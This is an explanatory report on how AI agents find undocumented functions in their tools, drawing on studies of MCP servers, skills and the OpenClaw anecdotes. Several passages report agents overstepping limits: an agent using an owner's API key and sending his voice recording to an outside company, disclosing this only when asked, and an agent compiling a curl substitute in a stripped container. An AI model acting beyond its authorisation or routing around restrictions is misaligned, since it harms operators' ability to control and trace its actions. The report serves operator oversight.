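# How AI agents discover undocumented functions of their tools, and why this worries operators

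## How an agent finds out what its tools can do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it to work and is responsible for what it does. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a web service or a program that installs other programs. Most software can do more than its users have read about, and people usually learn only the functions they need. Many agents can search the manual, open the source code and try a call to see what comes back, all within one task. As a result, they sometimes find functions that the operator did not know about or did not mean them to use. An undocumented function is one that works but is missing from the description or manual the operator relied on.

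### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how such a system runs, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as an example. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tool descriptions. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model produces a message for the user. Earlier outputs stay in the prompt until the harness condenses it for length, so help text printed by a tool can still influence calls many steps later.

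An agent can discover an undocumented function through an error message. In an invented example, a company gives its agent a tool called make_report. The description reads "writes a sales report for one month and saves it as a PDF" and lists one parameter, the month. The code also accepts an unlisted parameter, export_to, which copies the underlying sales table to any web address. Someone asks the agent for the March report "and the figures behind it". The model requests a call with the month and a guessed parameter, export. The tool rejects the call and prints the names it accepts, month and export_to. The harness returns that text to the model, which uses export_to in its next request. Nobody at the company told the agent about this option, and they may not know it exists.

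### Where knowledge of a tool comes from

The model receives a description of each tool before it makes any call. The description names the tool and explains what it does and what each parameter means (Han, Uzuoka and Ueda, 2026, *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*). Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports large gains in performance from small refinements to the wording. Sometimes the description is all the model has to go on. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a program called a server present its tools to any agent that supports it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model planning its calls over MCP sees the description but not the code.

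That restriction no longer applies once the agent has a file reader or a command line, because it can then open the manual and, if the code is on the same machine, the code too. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped giving the model pre-selected snippets of a codebase and gave it a search tool instead. The team later added instruction files that point to other files, which the model reads when it needs them.

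An agent also learns from failed calls. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared agents that had a fixed list of tools with agents that had only a terminal and a filesystem. One task was to order an iPad from a company catalogue. The agent with the fixed list found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket instead. The terminal agent sent badly formed requests and tried addresses that did not exist, then worked through alternatives until the order went through. Anthropic advises toolmakers to write error messages that give specific corrections instead of bare codes. This is sensible advice, but such messages can also reveal undocumented options.

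Even an accurate manual omits details that an agent can learn from a trial call. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of documentation that lists `open(path)` and `read(handle)` without showing what a handle looks like. Calling `read` on a file name fails, but an agent that has tried both functions knows that `read` needs the value `open` returns. For some tools, no manual could be complete. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) cites search engines, whose behaviour their makers cannot fully predict, and tools that work only after a successful call to another tool.

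The remaining source is training, which requires no access to anything. Training data usually includes a great deal about common programs, so a model may be able to use options that the description in its prompt omits. Its recall is less reliable for rare software. Han and colleagues, who connected agents to engines that simulate soil grain by grain, name misremembered syntax as a central difficulty, because the engines' commands seldom appear in training data. Training is probably the hardest source for an operator to inspect, because no session log shows how the model learned of an option.

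### Documented, reachable and authorised actions

Three sets of actions help to specify what an operator has missed. The documented actions, D, are those covered by the descriptions and manuals the operator relied on. The reachable actions, R, are everything the agent can actually do with its tools, credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) and network connections. The authorised actions, A, are those the operator has approved or would approve if asked. The report tool provides an example of each combination that matters here.

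| Action | In D? | In R? | In A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the March report | yes | yes | yes |
| Copy the sales table to the company's own archive with export_to | no | yes | yes |
| Copy the sales table to an outside address with export_to | no | yes | no |
| Overwrite the signed February report, as the manual warns can happen | yes | yes | no |
| E-mail the report, a feature in the manual that the installed version lacks | yes | no | yes |

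R minus D, the reachable actions the operator has not read about, contains both exports. R minus A, the reachable actions the operator would refuse, contains the outside export and the overwriting. Only the outside export is in both sets, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. If the company documents export_to, both exports move into D, but the outside export is still reachable and unwelcome. If the company blocks outside addresses, the outside export leaves R, but the company still does not know that its agent can copy tables to the archive.

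R minus A can be large even when the documentation is perfect. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues of one repository on the code-storage site GitHub. The task needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can reach. Parkinson and colleagues call this total the agent's "effective authority". They define it as every operation on every resource that the agent can cause the system to perform at a given time, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Their definition is close to R. The time matters because some actions in R enlarge R. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of access to credential management, which would let an AI system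 escalate its own privileges.

A is the vaguest of the sets. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a user's literal words entail from what the user would want and what the organisation's policy permits. A customer who asks a banking agent to "check my balance" has asked for one lookup. An agent that also fetches the transaction history has gone beyond the request but may still have done what the customer wanted. "Would approve if asked" depends more on wishes and policy than on wording, so people can agree on every fact about D and R and still disagree about whether an action lies in A. Access controls do not remove this difficulty, because an agent can still pick a needlessly powerful tool within the limits they put on R, as *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes.

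### Why nobody can list what a command line can do

An operator could in principle write out R for an agent with a handful of narrow tools, but not for one with a general command line. Codex's description of its own command-line tool begins "Runs a shell command and returns its output", and the parameters include the command, the folder to work in and a time limit. If the operator has read nothing else, that short entry is the whole of D. R includes every program on the machine, with every option it accepts, applied to every file the agent's account can open and every address the network allows. The agent can also combine programs, and a machine with 300 of them allows 27 million ordered sequences of three, not counting options or file names. Because the agent can also write and run new programs, a list of R would have no natural end.

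An operator can still put a boundary around R without listing its contents, usually with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and addresses a tool can touch. Operators need to check which tools the sandbox covers. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Those servers can also change the tools they offer during a conversation, so an earlier inventory may be wrong.

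### Five kinds of undocumented function

Undocumented functions differ in where they come from, and an operator would have to look in a different place for each kind.

- Manual-only functions appear in the manual but not in the tool description. If export_to has an entry deep in the make_report manual, an operator who read only the description has missed it, while an agent that searches the manual may not.
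- Code-only functions appear in no text except the program itself. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a tool whose description promises to search local files by name and whose code also searches cloud storage.
- Marked-off functions are present but carry a sign that they are not for this use, such as a comment reading "internal testing only" or a setting that is off by default.
- Unguarded functions are ones nobody designed. They arise from a missing check or a side effect. If make_report accepts a file path where it expects a month, it may print the contents of any file on the machine.
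- Combined functions need two or more tools. If make_report saves into a folder and a second tool publishes that folder on the web, the pair can publish the sales figures, which neither tool does alone.

The boundaries are not strict, since a manual can cover an option and also mark it as internal. A function can also exist in the code without being in R. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) catalogues 19 issues in which servers failed to make their tools available in a usable form, including tools that existed in the code but that no client could see. An agent could call a hidden tool only by another route, such as running the code from a command line. Bechard and colleagues likewise found servers that keep whole groups of tools unavailable until someone changes an opt-in setting, which an agent with write access to the configuration file could do itself. Marked-off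 functions, unlike the rest, carry a mark that the agent can read as evidence about A.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes combined functions mathematically. Let cl(X) be everything obtainable from a set of functions X, and suppose the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. If f is forbidden, u₁ and u₂ each pass inspection separately, even though an agent with both can obtain f. An operator who reviews tools one at a time therefore cannot rule out combined functions. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known this pattern. Spera also examined recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended jointly on several earlier ones. This figure shows how common the structure is in ordinary work, but not how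 often it leads to harm.

### Discovery, use and disclosure

When an agent encounters an undocumented function, it may learn of the function (discovery), act on it (use), and tell the operator about it (disclosure). These are three separate events.

An agent can discover a function without using it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted an extra command in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated everyday apps, with help text stating that the command "returns the complete solution to this task". The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b retrieved that text in 97.54% of runs but called the command in only 0.53%. The model is well behind the best agents of late 2026, so this rate is a poor guide to how they would behave. An agent can also use a function it hasn't discovered. Shi and colleagues give the example of a file search that first opens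 the folder's permissions to every account on the machine. An agent that sees only the tool's description would trigger this change without any sign that it had happened.

Use is much easier to record than discovery or disclosure, because tool calls are logged. Engländer and colleagues could detect it by searching the agents' commands for the name of the planted solution. They measured discovery by counting the runs in which the help text entered the prompt, which shows that the model received the text but not that it took the text into account. Mao and colleagues divide the process more finely, into exposure to a tool's documentation, investigation of the tool, usable evidence from that investigation, and correct use. To check disclosure, someone also has to compare the log with what the agent told its operator. Anthropic advises toolmakers that what agents leave out of their feedback can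 matter more than what they include. Most of the evidence on undocumented functions shows only that an agent called the function. It often leaves open whether the agent read about the function, guessed it or found it by accident, and whether the operator ever learned of it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the operator as the party that chooses the model and the tools, supplies the credentials and takes responsibility for the result. It defines a trustworthy system as one in which people can trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Operators therefore fear that an agent able to find functions they have not read about will use their credentials to do things in their name that they did not foresee and would not have approved. They chose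 the tool based on its description, and they wrote their rules and tests for the functions they knew. They also fear learning what happened late, or not at all.

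## Agents built to read their own manuals and code

Developers often want their agents to find functions that nobody listed. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can use any files and accounts the user gives it access to. Willison (2026) dates the first entry in its code history to 25 November 2025. Less than three months later it had 196,000 stars on GitHub. Steinberger renamed it several times, so some early documents call it Clawdbot or Moltbot.

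### How OpenClaw learns about itself

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger says he "made the agent very aware" of its source code, how it runs inside its harness, where its documentation is and which model it uses. For a long time, users had to download the source code and build the program themselves to install it, so the code was on the same disk as the agent. A user who disliked something could ask for a change, and the agent would edit its own software. Steinberger says he barely planned this. He had been using the agent to debug itself by asking it which tools it could see, having it call one, and telling it to read the source code when something went wrong.

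Much of this knowledge comes from a few lines in the prompt. According to *System prompt*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the harness gives the model the locations of the manuals and source code, and instructs it to consult the manuals first about commands, settings and architecture. If the user installed a ready-made package, the prompt includes the code's GitHub address and an instruction to review the code whenever the manuals are incomplete or out of date. An OpenClaw agent that finds a function missing from the manuals may therefore be following instructions in its prompt.

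OpenClaw places some restrictions on self-modification. The tool that edits its configuration blocks changes to certain settings that govern how the agent runs commands. The prompt also instructs the model to update the software only when the user explicitly asks, but the same page describes safety guardrails in the prompt as advisory.

### The voice message

Steinberger's favourite story about the agent dates from its first prototype. In November 2025 he spent an hour connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code, so that he could message the agent on his computer from his phone and get its answers in the chat. He spent a few more hours adding support for images, then took the prototype on a trip to Marrakesh, where he used it to translate and to find restaurants. While walking around the city, he sent it a voice message without thinking. He had written no support for audio, but the typing indicator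 appeared and the agent replied a few seconds later.

Steinberger asked the agent how it had done that. The table lists the steps the agent described, according to Steinberger, and an estimate of what he would have said if the agent had asked first.

| Step | What it involved | Would he have approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a file that had no extension and recognise Opus audio | A file he had just sent | Almost certainly |
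| Convert the file with FFmpeg, a media program | A program on his computer | Almost certainly |
| Look for Whisper, a speech-recognition program, and find it missing | His installed software | Almost certainly |
| Take an OpenAI key from the environment, the settings that programs on the machine can read | A credential in his name | Yes, by his later statement |
| Send the file to OpenAI with curl, a program for web requests, and get text back | A recording of his voice, sent to an outside company | Probably |

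When people objected that the agent had used the key without permission, Steinberger replied, "I put the key in the environment exactly for that reason," according to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave to OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026), a full translation of the interview, includes his reasoning that a script in that environment could use the key, so his bot should be able to use it too. He is assuming that the agent was authorised to use whatever it could reach. That may well describe his own wishes, but he gave this approval afterwards and was pleased with the result. An operator who left a key in the same place for one particular program might have answered differently.

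Sending the recording also disclosed data, which is a separate issue from using the credential. The prototype already passed Steinberger's messages to Anthropic's model, but the recording went to a second company. He does not seem to have minded, and transcription became an official feature within weeks of the trip, which moved the action from R minus D into D. Clawdbot's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2025), a documentation page dated 5 December, describes transcription as an option that stays off until the user names a program for it, and gives an example that uses OpenAI's service. That default suggests Steinberger did not assume other owners would approve of what he had welcomed on his own machine. Later OpenClaw documentation describes transcription as automatic, with a configured key for an outside provider taking precedence over a speech program on the user's machine.

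This is a combined function, one of the five kinds of undocumented function. FFmpeg converts audio, curl sends files to web addresses, and OpenAI's endpoint turns speech into text. None of them alone lets a WhatsApp relay answer a voice message. The relay was also partly unguarded, since Steinberger had built it for text and images but it passed on a sound file instead of rejecting it. The agent need not have read a manual or its own code. The model's training probably covered FFmpeg and curl, so the agent needed to inspect the machine only to find out that Whisper was missing and a key was available.

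The agent disclosed all this only when Steinberger asked. In another version of the story, which Stellar Moments also summarises, the agent responded as if nothing unusual had happened. A less curious owner would have got a useful answer with no sign in the chat that a recording had gone to OpenAI.

### Why builders let agents look things up

One reason to have an agent look things up in its own manual is to keep the prompt short. Text that the model rarely needs still takes up room and can distract it from its main job. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code asked the agent about its own features, and it could not answer. The Claude Code team did not want to put the whole manual in the prompt for occasional questions, so it gave the model a link to the documentation. The model then found the answers but loaded large chunks of text in the process. The team eventually built a helper agent that searches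 the manual separately and returns only the answer. Anthropic concedes that Claude can still get confused about how to set itself up.

OpenClaw keeps its prompt short by using "skills", instruction files that the model opens only when needed, like those in Claude Code. The prompt lists only each skill's name, description and file location. According to the documentation, this lets makers of add-on tools supply long operating guides without putting all of it into every tool description. Any function described only in such a guide is manual-only.

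Steinberger goes further with command-line programs. As TBPN Digest (2026) summarises his argument, these need hardly any description, because an agent that knows a command's name can call up its help menu, load what it needs and run the command. He also adds options that models wrongly assume exist, such as --log, so that calls using them don't fail.

Agents that can investigate are also better at getting past obstacles. Steinberger later put his agent in an isolated container with very few programs and asked it to look at a website. The container did not even have curl. He told the agent to be creative, and it used a C compiler and basic network connections to write a crude replacement, according to Wallstreetcn's translation. Steinberger had asked for this and was delighted. But an operator who had removed curl to keep an agent off the web would have failed, because the agent could replace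 it as long as it had a compiler and a network connection.

### One general tool or many narrow ones

Anthropic's Claude Code team asks whether a builder should give an agent one general tool, such as a command line, or fifty specialised ones. Claude Code has about 20, and the team is reluctant to add more because each one gives the model another option to consider. Narrow tools can also become a hindrance as models improve. Early versions of Claude Code had a to-do list tool, and the harness inserted a reminder of the goal every five turns. The reminders led later models to treat the list as binding even when they needed to change course, so the team replaced the tool.

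Steinberger prefers general tools. In OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview (English transcript, verbatim)*, he says he is happy that he built no MCP support into OpenClaw. Another of his programs converts MCP servers into ordinary commands, which the agent can start using without a restart. He argues that models are good at using the command-line programs that people use, and that an agent can have any number of them.

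These opinions come from experience, but *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (Hellin, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements. The agents in the study answer questions about digital building models, the files in which architects and engineers record a building's parts. These files vary so much that a door's width may appear under Width, Rough Width, NominalWidth or the German word Breite. An earlier system by some of the same researchers had 29 hand-written tools. They traced 25% of its failures to faulty tools and 20% to missing ones.

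The new system lets the agent write Python code, run it on the building file, read the output and write more code, until it can answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The researchers may also supply documentation or ready-made tools to help, but the agent keeps full code execution either way.

The test used 514 questions that the researchers had set aside during development. With no aids, an exploring agent running GLM 4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, answered 56.0% correctly. The same model answered 19.1% correctly when it could write and run only one block of code. One question asked for the volume of concrete in a building's walls, a figure the file did not contain. The exploring agent took 13 rounds, including several failed calls, to work out an answer from the wall layers. The single-attempt agent gave no answer. The researchers then compared how different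 aids affected exploring agents running GLM 4.7 and the smaller GLM 4.5 Air.

| Aids supplied | GLM 4.7 | GLM 4.5 Air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Documentation | 56.6% | 30.6% |
| Hand-written tools | 55.4% | 15.4% |
| Automatically generated tools | 55.4% | 23.8% |

None of the aids significantly affected the stronger model. Documentation helped the weaker model, but hand-written tools seriously hurt its performance because it kept calling them without making progress until it ran out of rounds. The agents' prompt included an instruction to prefer supplied functions when available, which may have contributed.

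The experiment is strong evidence that exploring and retrying beats a single attempt. It is weaker evidence about how general tools compare with narrow ones, because no agent in it had to rely on narrow tools alone. The earlier 29-tool system scored 80%, but on a different set of only 99 questions. Hellin and colleagues also caution that they tested two models from one family, ran each configuration once, and used a programming library that the models had probably seen in training. Documentation might matter more for a less familiar library.

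Exploration poses little risk here because the agents worked in a sandbox without network access and mostly discovered how each file arranged its data. As with a command line, though, the list of supplied tools doesn't limit what the agents can do with R.

### How far to trust builders' stories

Steinberger's Marrakesh story is an anecdote that he tells because it impressed him and conveys the appeal of his software. Failures make worse interview material, so anecdotes like this cannot show how often exploration succeeds or how often it has unwelcome results. Steinberger also had a professional interest in the subject. OpenAI hired him in February 2026, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, and released its interview with him after he had joined.

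A more specific weakness of the voice-message story is that the list of steps comes from the agent itself. Steinberger saw the typing indicator and the reply, and he knew he had built no audio support, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the agent found some way to transcribe the message. But he relies on the agent's answer to his question for how it did so. That answer could be an accurate summary if the model still had its earlier tool calls in its prompt, but otherwise it may have been a plausible reconstruction. His accounts don't make clear which it was.

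They also differ in their details. In the transcript from OpenClaw Tutorials, the reply took nine or ten seconds, and the agent chose not to install Whisper because the download would have been slow. In one of the versions Stellar Moments summarises, the reply took five seconds, and the agent turned to OpenAI because installing Whisper had failed. The reason matters because Steinberger cites the choice as a sign of the agent's good judgement, whereas a failed installation would show only that it tried something else. A session log could confirm which reason is correct.

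These stories are better evidence of what builders want. Steinberger and the Claude Code team both consider discovery useful and design their products to encourage it, so operators should not expect later versions to treat it as a fault and remove it.

Steinberger reports that he once put his agent in a public Discord chat without a sandbox. He shut it down before going to bed, but forgot that he had set up a background service to restart it within five seconds. He woke to more than 800 messages, and the agent had answered every one. He read them and found nothing malicious. In AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, he later advised letting a personal agent take instructions only from its owner, sandboxing any agent in a group chat, and keeping few secrets within its reach.

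## What agents read, and what tool documentation leaves out

Steinberger's anecdotes concern one person's agent, so they don't show how often agents in general consult documentation unprompted. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, counted this in real coding sessions that developers volunteered from their own command-line agents. Of the 559 sessions they sampled, 557 had usable data. These contain 94,813 events, where an event is one recorded step such as a file read, a code edit or a test run. Only 3,033 events (3.2%) involve documentation, but they occur in 316 sessions, more than half of the total.

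### How the researchers counted

The logs came in four incompatible formats, so Gao and Chen wrote an extractor for each and converted the events to one set of 20 types. Some agents do nearly all their file work through the command line, where file names appear only in the text of commands. Until the researchers parsed those commands, one family of agents seemed never to access documentation. The final counts matched the dataset's own count of tool calls in five of the six sessions they spot-checked.

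The researchers identified documentation by file path. Fixed rules classified the recognisable names but left 54% of documentation events in a residual category, so they had a language model label most of the 527 paths involved. Nobody has checked those labels by hand. This matters most for agents' working notes (plans, brainstorms and review logs that agents write for their own use), a category that emerged only from the model's labels.

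| Type of document | Share of all 3,033 interactions | Share of the 1,615 that were lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files for agents | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| Task descriptions and requirements | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Configuration | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| README files | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Interface references | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The second column includes writing as well as reading, because agents edit and create documentation almost as often as they consult it. Instruction files and working notes make up 60.5% of all interactions. An agent would be most likely to find a manual-only function in an interface reference, which lists a program's functions and parameters, but these references account for 40 events in the whole sample. Instruction files that come with skills can also document functions, but the published categories do not separate them from files about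 a project's conventions.

Gao and Chen assigned each interaction a trigger by looking at the four events before it. They classed 70.2% as self-initiated, 20.4% as following a user's instruction and 7.5% as following a failure. For lookups alone, 62.5% were self-initiated and 9.7% followed a failure. The "self-initiated" label is too broad, since it would usually include interactions prompted by an instruction five steps earlier, and probably those prompted by a standing instruction to consult the manual, like the one in OpenClaw's prompt. The sample over-represents the less common agents. Weighting it to match the mix of agents in the full dataset lowers the self-initiated share to 61.9% and the share for instruction files and notes to 55.1%.

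### What agents do after reading

Agents followed a documentation read with another read in 27.0% of cases and with reasoning in 24.5%. They edited code immediately after only three of 1,328 reads. Within the next three events, agents edited code after 23.2% of lookups, compared with 22.1% of other events. The gap widens when the researchers adjust for the stage of the session and other factors, but they consider the link unresolved. They are more confident that agents test less after a lookup. Agents ran a test within three events after 0.5% of lookups, compared with 2.2% of other events.

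None of this measures whether agents used what they read. Text from a manual can influence a tool call long after the three-event window ends, and an agent can use a newly found option without editing any code.

The data on failures may be more relevant to undocumented functions. Gao and Chen found 2,034 episodes in which a test, a build or a tool call failed, and recorded the agent's first response to each.

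| First response to a failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Read code | 31.0% |
| Retry the same action | 19.9% |
| Edit directly | 15.3% |
| Search code | 12.3% |
| Read documentation | 5.4% |
| Ask the user | 0.4% |

In the remaining episodes, the agent took no recovery action within the period the researchers examined. Agents read code almost six times as often as documentation, and could come across functions there that appear only in code. Most of that code was probably the project under repair, though, not the source of the agents' own tools. As the last row shows, agents turned to the user first in nine of 2,034 episodes, so operators can't count on hearing about an obstacle before the agent has tried to get around it.

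The study covers only files in the project's repository and a few explicit calls to documentation services. It misses websites, comments inside code and anything the model learned in training. It also misses instruction files that the harness loads automatically, unless the agent opens them again. Help menus printed by commands are presumably excluded too, although Steinberger expects agents to learn about command-line programs from them. The counts therefore understate how much agents read. Gao and Chen had planned to record the purpose of each read but dropped the idea because the same tool calls can serve many purposes. Their figures are good evidence that agents often read without a prompt from the user, but they do not show agents searching for hidden functions. An agent that opens an instruction file is more likely to be checking the project's code formatting rules.

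### What tool descriptions usually contain

An agent that does read a tool's documentation may find little in it. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 datasets used to train and test agents. Three of the researchers independently listed the kinds of information they found, then agreed on 17 fields. They counted by dataset because tools in the same dataset usually follow one template.

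| Information | Datasets that provide it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Tool name, and what the tool does | 14 |
| Names and types of input parameters | 13 |
| Which parameters are required | 10 |
| Which parameters are optional | 7 |
| What the returned values mean | 5 |
| Examples of use | 4 |
| Default values of parameters | 3 |
| Advice on when to use the tool | 2 |
| Conditions and restrictions on calls | 2 |

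Nearly all the datasets describe how to call a tool, but few describe its limits. An operator who reads only a description without those limits does not learn when a call is unsafe or what the tool does when the agent leaves out a parameter.

These frequencies are less informative about individual tools. One dataset, ToolLLM, supplies 16,464 of the 24,955 tools, so a field that appears in two datasets could be missing from almost every tool or present in most of them. The researchers also recorded whether a template has a place for parameters, not whether it lists every parameter the code accepts. The invented make_report tool would score well on this measure even though its description omits export_to.

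Lu and colleagues added or removed one field at a time in the documentation of 26 simulated office tools to find out how much the fields matter. On average, each change moved the agents' task success rate by 6.34 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Documenting restrictions on calls raised success in all three kinds of office work they report in detail, by between 0.75 and 11.25 points. Marking which parameters were required raised success by 2.5 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.61 points in email management. Twelve of the 17 fields helped some models but made no difference to others or hurt them.

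They then built a program that runs an agent, diagnoses its failed attempts, and adds, removes or rewrites fields for each tool until performance improves. On held-out test tasks, the revised documentation increased the success rate by an average of 95.89% relative to the original, nearly doubling it. The increase was this large partly because success had been very low in several kinds of task. The descriptions grew only from about 153 to 189 tokens, so a few missing lines can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. The effect may be smaller for newer models. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026, and documentation helped only the weaker model in Hellin and colleagues' experiment.

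When a tool's description leaves out something the task requires, an agent has reason to look for it in error messages, trial calls or source code. Any of these may also reveal functions the operator did not know about. This is an inference, since Lu and colleagues did not track what else their agents learned.

### Descriptions compared with code

Several research groups have compared documentation with the programs it describes. Most study servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which does not check whether a tool's description matches its code.

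Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, looked for functions that the documentation omits. Their software traces which functions call one another in a server's code and has a language model summarise what each chain of calls does. The model also summarises the README and similar files, and the software then measures how much of the code's behaviour they describe. They ignored documented features that the code lacks, because these hide nothing.

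Of 10,240 servers, 5,303 matched their documentation fully, 3,544 matched it by at least 80%, and the remaining 1,393 (13.6%) fell below that. Nearly half of the servers therefore had something that the software could not find in their documentation. The worst mismatches were rarer among popular servers, but so were full matches, which fell from 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars to 29.1% of those with between 1,000 and 9,999.

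Li and colleagues describe three servers in more detail:

- longport-mcp offers access to a stockbroker's trading service, and its documentation omits the functions that submit and cancel orders.
- mcpx-py, a toolkit for building MCP software, contains an undocumented function, killtree, that can stop any process on the machine along with everything that process started.
- zerops-mcp claims read-only access to GitHub but includes a function that changes user information.

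An agent could not necessarily discover all three. The comparison is between code and files such as the README, but the model receives a separate list of tools from the server. If longport-mcp includes order submission in that list, the agent has access to that information from the start, and only an operator who relied on the README is unaware of it. If killtree is an internal helper that the server never offers as a tool, an agent could not call it through MCP. Sometimes a function is missing from the list by accident. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* attributes 16 of its 19 issues with unavailable tools to mistakes in how the server declared or registered the tools.

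Shi and colleagues compared each tool's code with what the model sees of the tool, which is its name, parameter list and description. Their program collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, along with the local functions that each tool calls, up to three levels deep. A language model then checked each tool twice. One prompt asked whether the description and code were consistent, and the other asked whether they were inconsistent. A third prompt settled disagreements. On a sample that people had labelled, the first prompt alone caught only 47% of the real mismatches. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

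The program found that 2,170 tools had no description at all. Of the other 17,030, it flagged 1,907, or 11.2%, as inconsistent, and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool. Many of these mismatches do not involve an undocumented function. The most common type, at 35.4%, is a description that overstates what the code does. Undeclared side effects, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere, make up 24.8%. The remaining 39.8% consists of undeclared functions, descriptions of the wrong task and descriptions too vague to judge. The share of described tools that do something their description omits is therefore probably well below 11.2%. It would be about 2.8% if none of that remainder were undeclared functions, and about 7.2% if all of it were.

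Some of the cases are serious. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploads them to an outside company. Another is described as only repeating a message, but it adds a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. A third submits orders to a financial exchange, and its description says the user will have to confirm each one, but the code contains no such step. Shi and colleagues class the third case mainly as overclaiming. For an operator it may be as bad as a hidden function, because without the confirmation step the agent can submit an order the user would have refused.

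People checked the program by reviewing 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. They found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches. The program passed about 15,000 tools, so the same miss rate would mean nearly 400 missed mismatches, and the true share of inconsistent tools would be about 13%. This correction is rough because it is based on only five cases.

Another audit, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), covers 10,831 MCP servers and lists smaller faults. In 3,449 cases, the tool description gives a parameter the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it does not mention what the tool returns. An agent that follows a description with a wrong parameter meaning can trigger an undocumented function by accident.

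### Skills that do more than they declare

A skill combines a manual with the scripts and settings a task needs, so the manual can stop matching the code within a single package. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, audited 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies. Of the skills they took from GitHub, 67.4% had at least one. That is the highest rate in any of these audits, but it reveals almost nothing about undocumented functions. The researchers considered code that does more than its documentation "typically benign" and excluded such cases by default, so only two appear in the final count. This suits their question of whether faulty skills make agents fail, because an extra option rarely breaks a task, but an operator worried about unapproved actions would want the excluded cases.

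Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, include them and give a formal definition. Let B be a behaviour that a skill's package implements. Reach(B) means that using the skill can trigger B, and Obs(B) means that B returns something to the agent or changes something outside the package. Corr(D, B) means that a declared behaviour D describes the same operation on the same object. Then:

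Undeclared(B) ⇔ Reach(B) and Obs(B) and there is no D such that Corr(D, B)

This is close to R minus D for a single package. The first two conditions exclude dead code and internal bookkeeping, which a simple comparison of text and source would wrongly count. The definition still depends on what the package declares anywhere, though an operator may have read only some of those declarations.

Meng and colleagues tested their detector on 633 skills that people had reviewed, of which 319 were inconsistent. The sample combined the 500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public skill directory, with 133 packages from a collection built to demonstrate attacks, so the overall share does not show how common mismatches are in general. But even if all 133 attack packages were inconsistent, at least 186 of the 500 popular skills (37%) had a mismatch of some kind, including cases where the code did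 not do what was promised. The detector caught 89% of the inconsistent skills but only 58% of the individual mismatches, so it is better at identifying skills that have a problem than at finding every mismatch in them.

Fan and colleagues also ran agents on 49 tasks, using both the original skill and a version in which they had repaired a single inconsistency. The agents read the skill in 97.1% of 441 runs. Gao and Chen's much lower figures come from ordinary work, whereas these agents were given a relevant skill and a request whose most direct solution required it. Agents evidently read a manual almost every time when it is available and clearly useful.

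Reading rates barely differed between the three models, but the agents behaved differently after reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried the skill's error into its final result in 30% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 12%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash more often ran into the error and still produced a correct result. An operator therefore can't predict what an agent will do from the manual it has read, even when the task is the same.

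### Web endpoints without a public manual

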